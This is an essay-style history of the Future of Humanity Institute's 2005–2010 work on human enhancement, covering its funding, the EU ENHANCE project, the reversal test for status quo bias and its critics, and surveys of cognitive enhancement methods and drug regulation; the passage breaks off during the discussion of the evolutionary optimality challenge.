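# The Future of Humanity Institute's work on human enhancement, 2005 to 2010

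## The institute, its funding and the European ENHANCE project

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. It brought philosophers together with mathematicians, computer scientists and economists to study humanity's long-term future. It later became known for work on artificial intelligence and on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Its first major project, however, was about whether healthy people should use drugs, genetics or devices to think better, feel happier, perform better at sport or live longer.

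The fullest account of those years is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), by Anders Sandberg, a researcher who joined in January 2006. Sandberg warns that the history "will not be unbiased, nor complete". The warning matters because Sandberg did much of the enhancement work and wrote the history when the institute was known for other work.

The institute's early mission statement helps explain why it began with bioethics. On its first website, in October 2005, the institute said it aimed to become "humanity's best effort at understanding and evaluating its own long-term prospects", and promised to study how technology "may change human beings and transform the human condition". If people a century from now live twice as long and remember far more, a forecast of humanity's prospects has to include what humans will be like. By October 2007 the institute had dropped the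 phrase about changing human beings from its mission statement.

### Enhancement, therapy and the two camps

Human enhancement means using medicine or technology to raise a person's capacities beyond what treating illness requires. A doctor who prescribes Ritalin to a child with an attention disorder is giving therapy, while a healthy student who takes the same pill before an examination is attempting enhancement. In *Human enhancement technologies*, a talk on a study for the European Parliament, Van Est (2012) distinguished interventions that only restore health or prevent illness, those that enhance in the course of therapy, and those with no therapeutic purpose. One awkward case is a vaccine, which gives a healthy person a new resistance to disease but does not count as enhancement under this scheme because it is preventive.

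Much of the difficulty in defining enhancement comes from the word "normal". Oxford's announcement of Bostrom and Savulescu's *Human Enhancement* (2009) referred to raising capacities "above normal levels". According to *Concluding Reflections* (2013), the closing chapter of a European policy volume, the theologian Peter Dabrock objected that such definitions can contain debatable value judgements that go unstated. The British philosopher John Harris held that only the consequences for wellbeing matter. If Harris is right, the distinction between therapy and enhancement has no moral significance of its own, and nobody can object to a drug merely because its user is healthy. Ruud ter Meulen, the Bristol ethicist who coordinated ENHANCE, found Harris's view too vague for policy. People who write rules need a definition, even if it includes a value judgement.

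By 2005 the dispute over whether to permit enhancement had two camps. Transhumanists wanted societies to develop enhancement technologies, make them widely available, and give individuals broad choice over their use. Their main reason was the size of the possible gain. Bostrom argued in his 2003 paper *Transhumanist Values* that some wonderful ways of being may be inaccessible to present humans but open to posthumans, possible future beings whose capacities greatly exceed ours.

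Bioconservatives wanted to restrict enhancement because they believed it threatened something valuable in human nature or dignity. The political theorist Francis Fukuyama gave a well-known version of this argument in the magazine *Foreign Policy* in 2004. He argued that equal rights rest on the belief that all people share a human essence, so a technology that lets some people alter that essence puts equality at risk. Bostrom replied in the same magazine that year.

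These two reasons do not directly answer each other, because the transhumanist points to goods that nobody has yet experienced and the bioconservative to a good that people already have and could lose. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much extra weight the existing state of affairs deserves. FHI's first well-known contribution, the reversal test of 2006, addressed that question.

### Martin's money and Savulescu's corridor

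The first money came from James Martin, a technology writer and philanthropist who saw the twenty-first century as a "make or break" period. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* lists $1,632,000 from Martin in 2005. The school Martin had endowed at Oxford, now the Oxford Martin School, later gave two smaller grants, £309,000 for 2009 to 2011 and £108,000 for 2012. At about $1.80 to the pound, the three grants total roughly £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012. A private donor gave another $300,000 in 2005.

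Sources give different dates for the institute's start and for the end of Martin's support. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* dates the founding to June 2005. The website went up in October, and the institute counted its publications from November. The University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life* says Bostrom became director in 2006. These dates are consistent with the institute existing formally from the middle of 2005 and taking on staff from January 2006. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* says Martin's direct funding stopped in 2012, while the School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) says 2015. Bostrom's list of grants supports the 2012 date. The later date may also cover a separate programme on future technology, which Bostrom directed at the School from 2011 to 2014.

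The institute was tiny. Sandberg remembers three salaried researchers besides the director. Timelines Wiki lists four who joined in 2006: Sandberg; Rebecca Roache, who worked on the ethics of enhancement and new technology; Rafaela Hillerbrand, who worked on decisions under risk; and Nicholas Shackel, a theoretical ethicist. The counts may differ because one of the four was paid from elsewhere. On either count, a large part of the staff worked on enhancement. Bostrom also wrote on it, as did Toby Ord, an associate of the institute and co-author of the reversal test.

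FHI shared offices with the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics in Littlegate House, a building of small university centres on St Ebbe's Street. The Uehiro Centre's director, the bioethicist Julian Savulescu, went further than most in arguing that enhancing people is morally obligatory as well as permissible. Savulescu also ran the Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences, a second group funded by Martin, and taught a weekly research seminar with Bostrom.

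Academic funders, Sandberg writes, prefer research with prestige, a track record, a clear target and a home discipline, and FHI had none of these at the start. Its work on enhancement gave it a home discipline in applied ethics. Bostrom and Savulescu, in *Human Enhancement Ethics*, describe enhancement as a topic that had grown over a decade into a major debate in that field. A philosopher on an appointment panel would know how to assess a paper about memory drugs, but not yet one about human extinction.

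### ENHANCE

The European project's full title was *Enhancing Human Capacities: Ethics, Regulation and European Policy*. The European Commission funded it under the Sixth Framework Programme, the EU's research budget at the time. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists it under the call FP6-2004-SCIENCE-AND-SOCIETY-9, with Bristol as coordinator. In its 2004 work programme, the Commission had already asked for ethical study of research to enhance mental and physical capacities, including developments in neuroscience.

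The applicants said they would document the science, evaluate it philosophically and socially, help policy-makers and inform the public. They called the technologies "dual-use" because methods that began as ways to heal people were also being used to improve healthy people. The four strands of the work were cognition, mood, physical performance in sport, and life extension.

Oxford was responsible for the cognitive part of the ENHANCE project. Cognitive enhancement means amplifying or extending core mental capacities, such as memory and attention, by internal or external means, so a notebook could in principle qualify as well as a pill. In *Enhancement Project Website* (2006), Sandberg, blogging as Anders3, described cognitive enhancement as "my part" of the project. He also built the project's website, which went up on 2 March 2006.

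The first workshops took place at St Cross College on 4 and 5 May 2006. The Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences reported in its newsletter that delegates from Oxford and Stockholm spent the first day on cognitive enhancement and the second on sport. Later that year, the project helped organise a conference in Beijing, timed to precede the 2006 World Congress of Bioethics, where Harris was among the participants. A further workshop on cognition followed on 27 and 28 March 2007.

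Savulescu and Sandberg took two papers to the congress, and the Program on the Ethics of the New Biosciences summarised both. One paper argued that people who link intelligence with unhappiness have misunderstood the data. If that is right, the data do not support the common worry that making people cleverer would make them unhappy. The other paper compared the ethics of genetic enhancement with the ethics of eating certain foods in pregnancy, which can affect a child's cognitive ability. Anyone who accepts the diet but rejects genetic enhancement has to explain what is wrong with the means, since the aim is the same.

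At Oxford, Sandberg (2007) wrote reports for the ENHANCE project on definitions of enhancement, the available cognitive technologies and the ethical topics they raise.

The project's most substantial product, *Enhancing human capacities* (Savulescu, ter Meulen and Kahane, 2011), appeared three years after the project ended and runs to more than 550 pages. According to a contributor note reproduced by the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln, ter Meulen coordinated ENHANCE, "in which most of the chapters of this book were produced". The Wellcome Collection's library catalogue also lists the book as an output of Savulescu's grant from the Wellcome Trust, the British medical charity, so ENHANCE was not its only source of support. Sandberg wrote the introduction to the part on cognition and, with Savulescu, a chapter on the social and economic effects of cognitive enhancement. Savulescu, Sandberg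 and Kahane wrote the opening chapter, which ties the concept of enhancement to wellbeing, a position closer to Harris's than to ter Meulen's.

Sandberg dates ENHANCE to 2006–2008, while Bostrom's list puts the grant application in 2005. An award in 2005 with work starting the next year would explain the difference. It would also explain why *Challenging Perceptions of the Ethics of Human Enhancement* reports £102,250 in European Union support for Savulescu's research between 2005 and 2008. The University of Oxford prepared this case study of his research for Britain's national research assessment. The case study does not name ENHANCE, but the dates, funder and subject match, and the sum is very probably all or part of Oxford's share of the project.

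Bostrom puts ENHANCE's total funding at $3 million, roughly £1.7 million at the same exchange rate, so £102,250 would be about six per cent of the total. Spread over three years, that sum might have paid for one junior researcher.

### Conviction or grants

FHI's members were clearly interested in human enhancement before they had funding to study it. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1997 (1998 according to Edge's *Nick Bostrom*), published on the transhumanist case for genetic enhancement in 2003, and gave a graduate lecture series with Savulescu in 2004 that had human enhancement in its title. Seminars in the autumn of 2005 helped shape the book *Human Enhancement*, months before the first ENHANCE workshop. When Bostrom set out the institute's programme at its welcome event, human enhancement was one of three work streams, alongside global catastrophic risks and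 better methods for thinking about very large questions.

Martin's first grant was worth about £900,000, nearly nine times the European funding recorded in Oxford's case study. Martin was also sympathetic to enhancement. In a keynote speech at a March 2006 forum in Oxford on life extension and enhancement, he suggested that humanity might need enhancement to solve many of its problems.

Sandberg admits, however, that money was short in the early years and that members sometimes had to work on subjects that mattered less to them "just to pay the bills". He recalls that the group produced the required "deliverables" for ENHANCE while keeping room for the questions it really wanted to pursue. The report also quotes an online comment complaining that, without unrestricted donations, "we have to chase academic funding pots".

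Between November 2005 and July 2007, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, 5 books and 20 reprints and translations, with 32 more journal papers in preparation. A handful of people were producing nearly two journal papers a month. Sandberg concedes that a fair amount of this output may have served grants more than the institute's purposes, and that its range of subjects caused some concern about a lack of focus. The figures are not broken down by subject, so they do not show how much of any grant-driven work was on enhancement.

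Hindsight probably colours the admission. By 2024 an FHI veteran had good reason to see extinction and AI as the institute's real work and the rest as a way to fund it. In March 2006 the same person wrote from Martin's forum on enhancement, "you can guess I feel right at home", and reported with satisfaction that the case for banning enhancement outright looked very weak. These remarks suggest a sincere interest in the subject. The institute most likely chose to study enhancement out of conviction, while the European grant determined some of the form the work took, namely the surveys of definitions, the literature reviews and the scheduled workshops. Without ENHANCE, the institute would still have written about enhancement, but it would probably have produced fewer papers about cognition drugs.

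The Commission was paying for an evaluation of enhancement, and the people doing the work at Oxford were the co-founder of a transhumanist association, a colleague who blogged about social science "from a transhumanist slant", and a bioethicist who thought enhancement was a duty. Their views did not make their arguments wrong, but gave a reader in 2006 good reason to check them closely. Others in Brussels also noticed the overlap between studying enhancement and promoting it. In a later study for the European Parliament, ETAG included a section on "Organised Transhumanists, Their Mentors and Milieus" under the heading "The Promotion of Human Enhancement".

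## The reversal test for status quo bias

In *The Reversal Test*, published in the journal *Ethics* in July 2006, Bostrom and Ord tried to settle how much weight the existing state of affairs deserves. They imagined a safe and affordable way of raising human intelligence and asked only whether its long-term consequences would be good on balance. They left open whether some moral rule might forbid the technique even if its results were good. They used "intelligence" as shorthand and thought the argument would work just as well for memory or verbal fluency alone.

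Nobody can calculate whether an enhancement would be good overall, because even a person who could foresee every consequence would still have to judge how good or bad each one was. People therefore rely partly on intuition, as they do when deciding whether to marry. Bostrom and Ord argued that removing a strong bias can improve such a judgement more than gathering more facts. They suspected that much of the opposition to enhancement came from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

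Some opponents of cognitive enhancement feared that smarter people would get bored sooner, invent worse weapons or oppress everyone else. Others doubted there would be any benefit. The bioethicist Søren Holm asked what status Eton, Oxford and Cambridge would have if everybody could go there. Bostrom and Ord found this opposition puzzling, since almost everyone approves of education, which also aims to improve thinking. But they admitted that their opponents could accuse them of a bias towards novelty, so they needed a way to decide between the two sets of intuitions.

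### Evidence for the bias

In one experiment, researchers gave one group of students decorated mugs and another group large Swiss chocolate bars, then let everyone trade. About 90% kept what they had. Because chance decided who got which gift, about half the students should have preferred the other one. Bostrom and Ord were cautious about this result because they were looking for mistaken judgements about which outcome is better, and a student who has grown fond of a mug makes no mistake by keeping it.

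A survey of electricity customers in California suited their purpose better. One group of customers had much more reliable service than the other, and each group chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the high-reliability group, 60.2% chose the service they already had and only 5.7% chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% kept their existing service and 5.8% chose the other group's more reliable one. Customers seem unlikely to be emotionally attached to an electricity tariff. However, they were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and a household used to power cuts may already have bought a generator.

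Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, may partly explain status quo bias. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When the researchers described the results as lives saved, 72% chose saving 200 people for certain over a one-third chance of saving all 600. When they described the same results as deaths, 78% preferred the gamble. Most changes bring both gains and losses, so a person who gives losses extra weight will tend to favour the status quo.

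Replications partly support the bias. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four scenarios from the 1988 study by William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser that first showed the bias experimentally. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and ran two rounds, with 311 and 316 American participants. In scenarios about a public budget, an investment portfolio and a college job, participants chose an option more often when it was presented as the status quo. The researchers found little or no effect in the fourth scenario, about the colour of a new car, and recommended caution about calling the bias pervasive.

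Xiao and colleagues suggested that changing the colour of a car costs nothing and holds no surprises, while participants could imagine hidden drawbacks to changing jobs. If so, the experiments partly measure reasonable caution. That is a problem for applying the results to enhancement, where the drawbacks of change are a large part of the dispute.

Many later studies reproduced the mug result, according to Heffetz and List, but the effect may shrink or disappear among people with experience of trading. Kübler (2022) reports a field experiment in a household survey that gave people either a towel or a notebook and let them swap. Only 32% swapped, but their willingness to trade was unrelated to loss aversion. People do seem to favour what they have, though the reason is less clear than it seemed in 2006.

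### The test and its rationale

To test for the bias, Bostrom and Ord asked the reverse question, whether safely lowering intelligence would be good. Most people who oppose raising intelligence would also oppose lowering it. They must then believe that present intelligence is at a local optimum, where a small change in either direction makes things worse.

The reversal test applies this reasoning to any quantity that can go up or down. People who think a change in one direction would have bad overall consequences are asked about a change in the other direction. If they think that would also be bad, they need to explain why no change to the quantity could improve matters. If they cannot, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

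The argument is easiest to see on a graph, with intelligence along the bottom and the goodness of the consequences up the side. At most points the curve slopes, so a small change in intelligence makes the consequences better in one direction and worse in the other. Small changes in both directions make them worse only at a peak. Peaks are rare, so it would be a coincidence if humanity's current level of intelligence were at one.

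Bostrom and Ord acknowledged in a footnote that the reversal test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a wide range of values on the graph is more likely to contain a peak. An argument for making people slightly cleverer is therefore weaker when transhumanists extend it to posthumans.

### Four answers an opponent could give

An opponent of enhancement passes the test by giving a good reason to oppose both changes. Bostrom and Ord considered four such reasons and rejected each in the case of intelligence.

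Evolution may already have found the best value for a trait. This is plausible for the ratio of heart size to body size, since natural selection would have removed people with badly proportioned hearts. Bostrom and Ord argued that intelligence is different, because modern life makes new demands on it and some of the old disadvantages of a large brain have shrunk. A large brain needs a lot of energy, but food is now easy to get in rich countries, and caesarean sections have eased the limit that the birth canal placed on head size. Evolution also selects for reproduction rather than for a good life. Bostrom and Sandberg later developed this reply into a separate method.

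Transition costs are another possible reason to prefer the status quo. The United States might be better off with metric units but still be right to avoid the expense of switching. Similarly, a cleverer population might need new school curricula, tax codes and games. Bostrom and Ord replied that society would bear these costs once and keep the benefits permanently, and that schools already rewrite their curricula for trivial reasons. They conceded that nobody could add up every cost, so judgments would again depend on intuition and its biases.

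Opponents can also appeal to the risk that enhancement might turn out much worse than expected. Bostrom and Ord pointed out that it might also turn out much better. Uncertainty favours leaving things alone only if the possible losses exceed the possible gains when both are weighted by probability. They imagined a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to raise its intelligence to the modern level. The tribe could not have foreseen science or poetry. Bostrom and Ord added that smarter people might reduce some threats to humanity.

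The last reason comes from person-affecting ethics, the view that what matters is benefiting people who exist already or will exist whatever we decide. On this view, there may be no reason to create cleverer people just because their lives would be better. Bostrom and Ord answered that existing people could benefit from a more capable younger generation, which might invent more cures and look after them better in old age. On enhancing people already alive, they pointed out that nobody thinks it wise to eat lead paint, which can lower intelligence. If losing a little intelligence is bad for a person, anyone who denies that gaining a little would be good has to explain why. A very large gain might turn a person into someone else, but children change enormously as they grow up and nobody regards that as a harm.

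The lead paint example is persuasive about one person's interests, but a more intelligent population might still compete more fiercely or build more destructive weapons. The argument about risk depends on estimates that nobody has, as Bostrom and Ord acknowledged when they said that intuition was unavoidable. They still concluded that the objections look "extremely implausible" once the bias is removed. That claim is much stronger than the test supports, because a person may have a reason without being able to state it on demand.

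### The double reversal test

Because transition costs were hard to weigh, Bostrom and Ord devised a longer version of the reversal test. In this version, a poison has entered the water supply and will cause everyone mild brain damage. No one can remove it and there is no other source of water, but scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by exactly enough to offset the damage. Surely people should take the therapy.

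Many years later the poison starts to clear. If nobody does anything, people will recover from the brain damage, keep the effects of the therapy and end up cleverer than they were before the poisoning. Adding more poison to the water to prevent this seems absurd. Yet leaving the water alone gives the same result as enhancing a population that was never poisoned. Bostrom and Ord therefore concluded that there is "a strong prima facie case" for enhancement in the ordinary situation too.

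The story separates two meanings of "status quo". One is the present level of intelligence, which people protect when they take the therapy. The other is whatever happens if nobody intervenes, which they protect when they leave the water alone. Bostrom and Ord thought the final judgement already took account of evolution, transition costs, risk and person-affecting ethics, because anyone who found one of these decisive would want to stop the rise in intelligence.

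Bostrom and Ord looked for differences between the poisoned society and an ordinary one. People in the poisoned society would have got used to the idea of the therapy, which might make the later rise in intelligence less upsetting, but they doubted that this would matter much. Direct enhancement might also set a precedent for more. In reply, they imagined a series of poisonings, each followed by therapy and recovery, and asked at which point anyone would want to keep the brain damage.

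A more serious difference is that preventing the rise causes a loss of its own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that higher intelligence brings 1 unit of benefit a year for 4 years, that society loses 5 units adjusting to any change in intelligence, and that poisoning the water to prevent a rise itself causes a loss of 2 units.

| Choice | Benefits last 4 years | Benefits last 20 years |
|---|---:|---:|
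| Raise intelligence, or let it rise | 4 − 5 = −1 | 20 − 5 = +15 |
| Lower intelligence | −4 − 5 = −9 | −20 − 5 = −25 |
| Poison the water to prevent a rise | −2 | −2 |
| Leave an unpoisoned society as it is | 0 | 0 |

Over 4 years, raising intelligence gets a score of −1 and lowering it gets −9. A person who opposes both changes has calculated correctly and shows no bias. The simple reversal test allows for this, because transition costs are a legitimate reason to oppose both.

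The double reversal test gives the wrong result if letting intelligence rise has a value of −1, poisoning the water to prevent the rise has a value of −2, and leaving an unpoisoned society as it is has a value of 0. When the original poison clears, people should let intelligence rise, because adding more poison would be worse. But enhancing an unpoisoned society would still be a loss, because that society could stay as it is without harm. The intuition about the water supply comes partly from the harm of adding poison, which an ordinary society doesn't have to do to stay the same.

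With these numbers, the test misleads whenever the total benefit is between 3 and 5 units. Over 20 years the benefit is far above that range, and raising intelligence scores +15. The test establishes only a prima facie case, which can be overturned here if the benefits don't last long enough to outweigh the burden of adjusting. Bostrom and Ord can fairly reply that they were discussing permanent enhancements with a one-off burden, which look more like the 20-year column. They could also ask readers to imagine that preventing the rise imposes no burden. That would repair the logic, but the choice to prevent the rise would no longer seem so absurd.

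### Cases that pass

Bostrom and Ord accepted that some defences of the status quo were unbiased. Making everyone four inches taller would have no obvious benefit, and clothes, buildings and vehicles suit people of the present height, so it is reasonable to oppose both an increase and a decrease. This position also passes the double reversal test. If growth hormone had been offsetting some cause of shortness and that cause disappeared, people might sensibly stop taking the hormone.

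The height example exposes a weakness in the argument from coincidence. Societies build for the people they have, so it may be no coincidence if people's present height is close to the best one for existing buildings. Schools, laws and jobs may suit present intelligence in the same way. Bostrom and Ord would count rebuilding them as a transition cost, but the example shows that the present value of a human trait is not a random point on the curve.

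The political philosopher Michael Sandel may pass the reversal test for a different reason. Sandel opposed genetic enhancement because he thought parents should be "open to the unbidden", meaning willing to accept children they did not design. Bostrom and Ord asked whether critics who objected to more parental control would welcome less of it. Sandel apparently would, so he does not treat the present amount of control as ideal.

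In its report *Beyond Therapy*, the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US government, raised concerns about much longer lives. It briefly considered whether lifespans were already too long, then said it would not want to shorten them. Bostrom and Ord complained that the council dropped the subject just when it owed readers an explanation.

Bostrom and Ord found the objection from inequality harder to answer. If only the rich could afford enhancement, they asked, would the world be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage instead? Someone who says no has to explain why the present intelligence of the rich is best for society. They admitted in a footnote that this question does not work for a person of average welfare, because equality is already at a local optimum there and moving that person up or down would reduce it.

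### Critics and replies

One criticism is that preferring the status quo can be rational. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, drew on the philosopher G. A. Cohen's principle that people have reason to preserve existing valuable things, even when they could replace them with something better. In the Book of Job, for example, God lets Satan destroy Job's family and later gives Job ten more children, but Job still has reason to regret the exchange.

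For Nebel, an existing thing is worth keeping only if it is valuable to begin with. Either raising or lowering intelligence might damage something valuable, such as an existing way of life, and a critic can give that as a reason for opposing both. Nebel called this a "partial" rescue, since the benefits of greater intelligence might still outweigh the damage.

Jonathan Pugh, Guy Kahane and Savulescu, whom Nebel cites, suspected that Cohen's principle displayed status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord can also accept the principle and ask how strong a reason it gives. By the time the poison clears, people have spent years building lives around their existing intelligence, so the principle gives them some reason to stop it rising. Few would feel much inclined to do so, even by a painless method. A critic can therefore hold this kind of conservatism without being irrational and still lack a strong case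 against enhancement.

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argued that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way for opponents to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than they thought. Clarke also doubted the *Australopithecus* example. With modern intelligence the tribe would probably have lived longer, but there is no good reason to think it would have been happier, since people in pre-industrial groups who lead uncomplicated lives seem to be at least as happy as people in industrial societies.

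This evidence does not help someone who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence. If intelligence makes no difference to happiness, losing a little of it should not make people unhappy either. A critic who objects that the loss would mean fewer medical discoveries has named a benefit of raising intelligence. Clarke's doubt that moral enhancement could make cleverer people less selfish is more useful to the opponent. More intelligence might make selfish people more dangerous, while less might leave them unable to run the technology they depend on. That would explain why both changes are bad, but the opponent would still have to show that the danger of raising intelligence outweighs the benefits.

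The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected in 2007 to the whole framing of the question. People who want society to act on a possible future normally have to produce evidence for it, as campaigners on global warming do. Nordmann thought Bostrom and Ord had reversed this burden, so that anyone unwilling to prepare for an unknowable future had to prove they were not biased. He compared this to creationists demanding that biologists prove evolution. He also accused the pair of offering a false choice between believing in a perfect human nature and endorsing enhancement.

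Clarke rejected the comparison with creationism. Creationists try to avoid overwhelming evidence for evolution, but opponents of enhancement have no comparable evidence for Bostrom and Ord to avoid. The charge of a false choice also fails, because the four possible answers and the example of height allow someone to reject both positions. The test applies only to people who have already judged that enhancement would have bad consequences. Someone who thinks the subject is premature, as Nordmann did, has made no such judgement and so has nothing to justify.

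Nordmann's deeper complaint was that Bostrom and Ord treated a human being as a collection of settings to adjust one at a time. He thought the double reversal test showed this even more plainly. Bostrom and Ord can reply that doctors and teachers also try to improve one ability without denying that it belongs to a whole person. But their graph varies intelligence while holding everything else constant, and in real people other things would change with it. Christian Weidemann also criticised the double test in a 2009 chapter on the burden of proof in applied ethics. According to Clarke, no philosopher seemed to have applied the double test in print by 2016.

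Other critics questioned why the test was designed to detect status quo bias rather than some other bias. *Neoliberalising Bioethics* (Birch, 2008) criticised the test as part of an "economistic" approach to ethics. Bostrom and Ord had quoted an earlier article by Birch as an example of the views they opposed. The article argued that if all parents selected for intelligence, no child would gain an advantage over any other. The best reply is still Bostrom and Ord's point that a cure for a disease is useful even when everybody has access to it.

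Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias in the ethics of emerging science*, compared status quo bias with its opposite, progress bias, using human enhancement as the case study. Hofmann observed that optimism and pessimism about new technology both rest on scarce evidence. The reversal test cannot detect undue optimism, because someone who wants more intelligence and would hate to have less passes it, however much they exaggerate the benefits. Bostrom, who co-founded a transhumanist association, was more likely to have a progress bias than a status quo bias.

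## Cognitive enhancement, the evolutionary heuristic and the 2009 volume

The reversal test addressed whether greater intelligence would be good, but not how to achieve it. In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2009) surveyed the available methods and the ethical and legal problems they raised. The journal received their manuscript in August 2006, during the ENHANCE project, and accepted it in March 2009. Most of the drug research they cited dates from 2006 or earlier.

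### From schooling to brain implants

Their definition of cognitive enhancement included education, coffee, memory tricks, gene therapy, search engines and Wikipedia, but excluded learning one narrow skill. *Smart Policy* (Bostrom and Roache, 2009), a chapter written for the ENHANCE book, also counted institutions that help groups think better, such as peer review and the convention against personal attacks in an argument.

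A pill looks ordinary on such a long list, and anyone who objects to it has to explain how it differs from the other items. It also looks weak by comparison. Bostrom and Sandberg acknowledged that computers had done far more than biology to improve people's ability to process information.

Some old methods work well. In the method of loci, which dates from antiquity, a person imagines walking through a building and leaving an object in each room as a reminder of an item on a list. To recall the list, they imagine the same walk again. Researchers who scanned competitors from the World Memory Championships found no systematic difference in brain anatomy. But the competitors showed more activity in brain areas that deal with space and navigation, and nearly all of them used this method.

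Among the drugs, modafinil, a treatment for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, had some of the most encouraging results. In laboratory tests published in 2003 and 2004, it helped healthy volunteers repeat longer strings of digits and plan better, and weaker performers seemed to gain most. It also improved attention in sleep-deprived doctors. Modafinil and amphetamine maintained performance better than naps during 24 hours without sleep, but naps were better over 48 hours.

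Other biological methods were further from use. One research group altered mice to produce more of one part of a brain receptor, which improved their learning and memory but made them more sensitive to some kinds of pain. In humans, each genetic variant seemed to explain less than 1% of the differences in intelligence, so inserting a few good ones would probably achieve little. Bostrom and Sandberg doubted that magnetic stimulation of the brain would ever be practical. They also thought healthy people could control a computer more safely and cheaply with their eyes, fingers and voice than with an implant.

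They warned that many of these effects were small or experimental, and that researchers needed to repeat the studies before anyone could fully trust them. They argued that many techniques would probably be less effective than their promoters claimed, but that with such a wide range of methods, it was very unlikely that all would fail.

This reassurance is weaker than it seems. If journals prefer to publish positive results, all the methods will look better than they are, and listing more methods does not correct this bias. The methods also included education and computers, whose success is not evidence that a pill will work.

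### What a small gain is worth

As a rule of thumb, Bostrom and Sandberg estimated that biomedical methods improve performance on typical test tasks by about 10 to 20%. Mental techniques could produce gains of 1,000% or more on narrow tasks. A person who can normally repeat seven digits would repeat eight after a 20% improvement and 77 after a 1,000% one.

Memory techniques produce larger measured gains than drugs, but they do not seem to help with complex everyday activities. A drug that slightly improved working memory might help with every task that depends on it, so Bostrom and Roache wanted to judge an enhancement by the breadth of the ability it improved as well as by the size of the gain.

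But they also admitted that there was very little evidence about the drugs' effects outside the laboratory. A drug might improve performance on the tested task but slightly worsen it on others that nobody measured, or its effect might fade with use. The argument for preferring a small improvement in many abilities to a large improvement in a few therefore depended on the drugs having broad benefits, which researchers had mostly assumed.

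To show that small gains matter, Bostrom and Sandberg cited an estimate that one extra IQ point raises income by 2.1% for men and 3.6% for women. Bostrom and Savulescu quoted a US military spokesperson who thought a small cognitive gain among the world's adults might affect the economy as much as the internet had.

These estimates need care because a 10% gain on a memory task is not a gain of 10 IQ points. Part of the extra income may also come from beating other people to better jobs, an advantage that would disappear if everyone were enhanced. Economists call a good positional when its value depends on other people not having it. If intelligence were purely positional, enhancing everyone would cost a lot of money and leave no one better off.

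Bostrom and Sandberg replied that most mental abilities are not purely positional. A good memory is useful even if everyone has one, and a person who solves a shared problem benefits others too. That is surely right, but the income figures do not separate the benefit to society from the advantage over competitors, so they are a poor guide to what enhancing a whole population would be worth.

Competition could also pressure people who do not want to be enhanced. If passengers prefer airlines whose pilots take alertness drugs, a pilot who refuses them may struggle to find work. Bostrom and Sandberg compared this with literacy, which societies force on children and which also changes how the brain processes language. The comparison shows that pressure alone does not make an enhancement wrong. Unlike literacy, however, alertness drugs must be taken repeatedly and can have medical side effects.

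### Licences, doctors and iodine

Bostrom and Roache mainly criticized the way governments license medicines. Regulators approve drugs that prevent, detect or treat disease, so a company with a pill that only helps healthy people is unlikely to get it approved. Every licensed drug with an enhancing effect had started as a treatment for a condition such as narcolepsy, Alzheimer's disease or attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

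They thought this discouraged companies from investing and made it hard for academics to get funding unless they linked their work to a disease. It also gave doctors a reason to call ordinary variation a disorder, since a diagnosis was the normal route to a prescription. Healthy people who wanted a drug had to find a sympathetic doctor, which favoured the well informed and well connected.

Bostrom and Roache proposed that regulators consider wellbeing rather than disease and weigh the risks of a drug against its benefits. One option was to allow any enhancement no riskier than activities such as smoking, mountain climbing or horse riding. Another was to license users, who would have to show that they understood the risks. They recognized that licensing might exclude people of low cognitive ability, who could have the most to gain.

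Smoking is a poor benchmark, because a drug could be very dangerous and still meet it. Wellbeing is also harder to test than disease. A trial can show whether a patient with narcolepsy stays awake, but the value of extra concentration depends on what a person wants to do with it. Bostrom and Sandberg suggested following large numbers of users and measuring their success in everyday life. They acknowledged that such studies would be expensive and raise privacy problems.

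Some of the most persuasive policy proposals concerned nutrition rather than new drugs. About two billion people lacked enough iodine, and Bostrom and Roache cited estimates that deficient populations lost an average of 12.5 to 13.5 IQ points. Iodised salt cost about five cents per person per year, and its cognitive benefits alone were worth an estimated 30 times that. Bostrom and Roache called the failure to solve the problem "morally and prudentially scandalous". They also wanted more research on infant formula, where the evidence was less settled.

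Iodine clearly shows the value of better cognition but gives little support for reforming drug licences, because treating a deficiency is therapy on most definitions and a bioconservative could readily support it. Governments had long protected cognition in similar ways, for example by limiting lead in paint and adding folic acid to cereals. The two papers used these policies to argue that society already valued what enhancement offered, but accepting enhancers for healthy people would still be a further step.

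### Why evolution has not already done it

Besides the legal obstacles, there was a biological reason to doubt that enhancement drugs would work. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, pointed out that doctors often fail even to repair the body, citing estimates that medical care causes 2 to 4% of deaths in the United States. Improving a healthy brain, which nobody fully understands, should be even harder.

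Bostrom and Sandberg therefore proposed that anyone considering an enhancement should ask why, if the change would be an improvement, humans have not already evolved that way. They called this the evolutionary optimality challenge. Unlike the reversal test, which put the burden of explanation on people who opposed a change, the challenge puts it on the person who proposes one. They described three kinds of satisfactory answer.

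The first is changed trade-offs, where a balance that suited our ancestors may no longer suit us. Quick blood clotting was valuable when wounds were common. Wounds are now less common, and clots contribute to heart disease, so some people may benefit from low-dose aspirin to reduce clotting, despite side effects such as stomach irritation.

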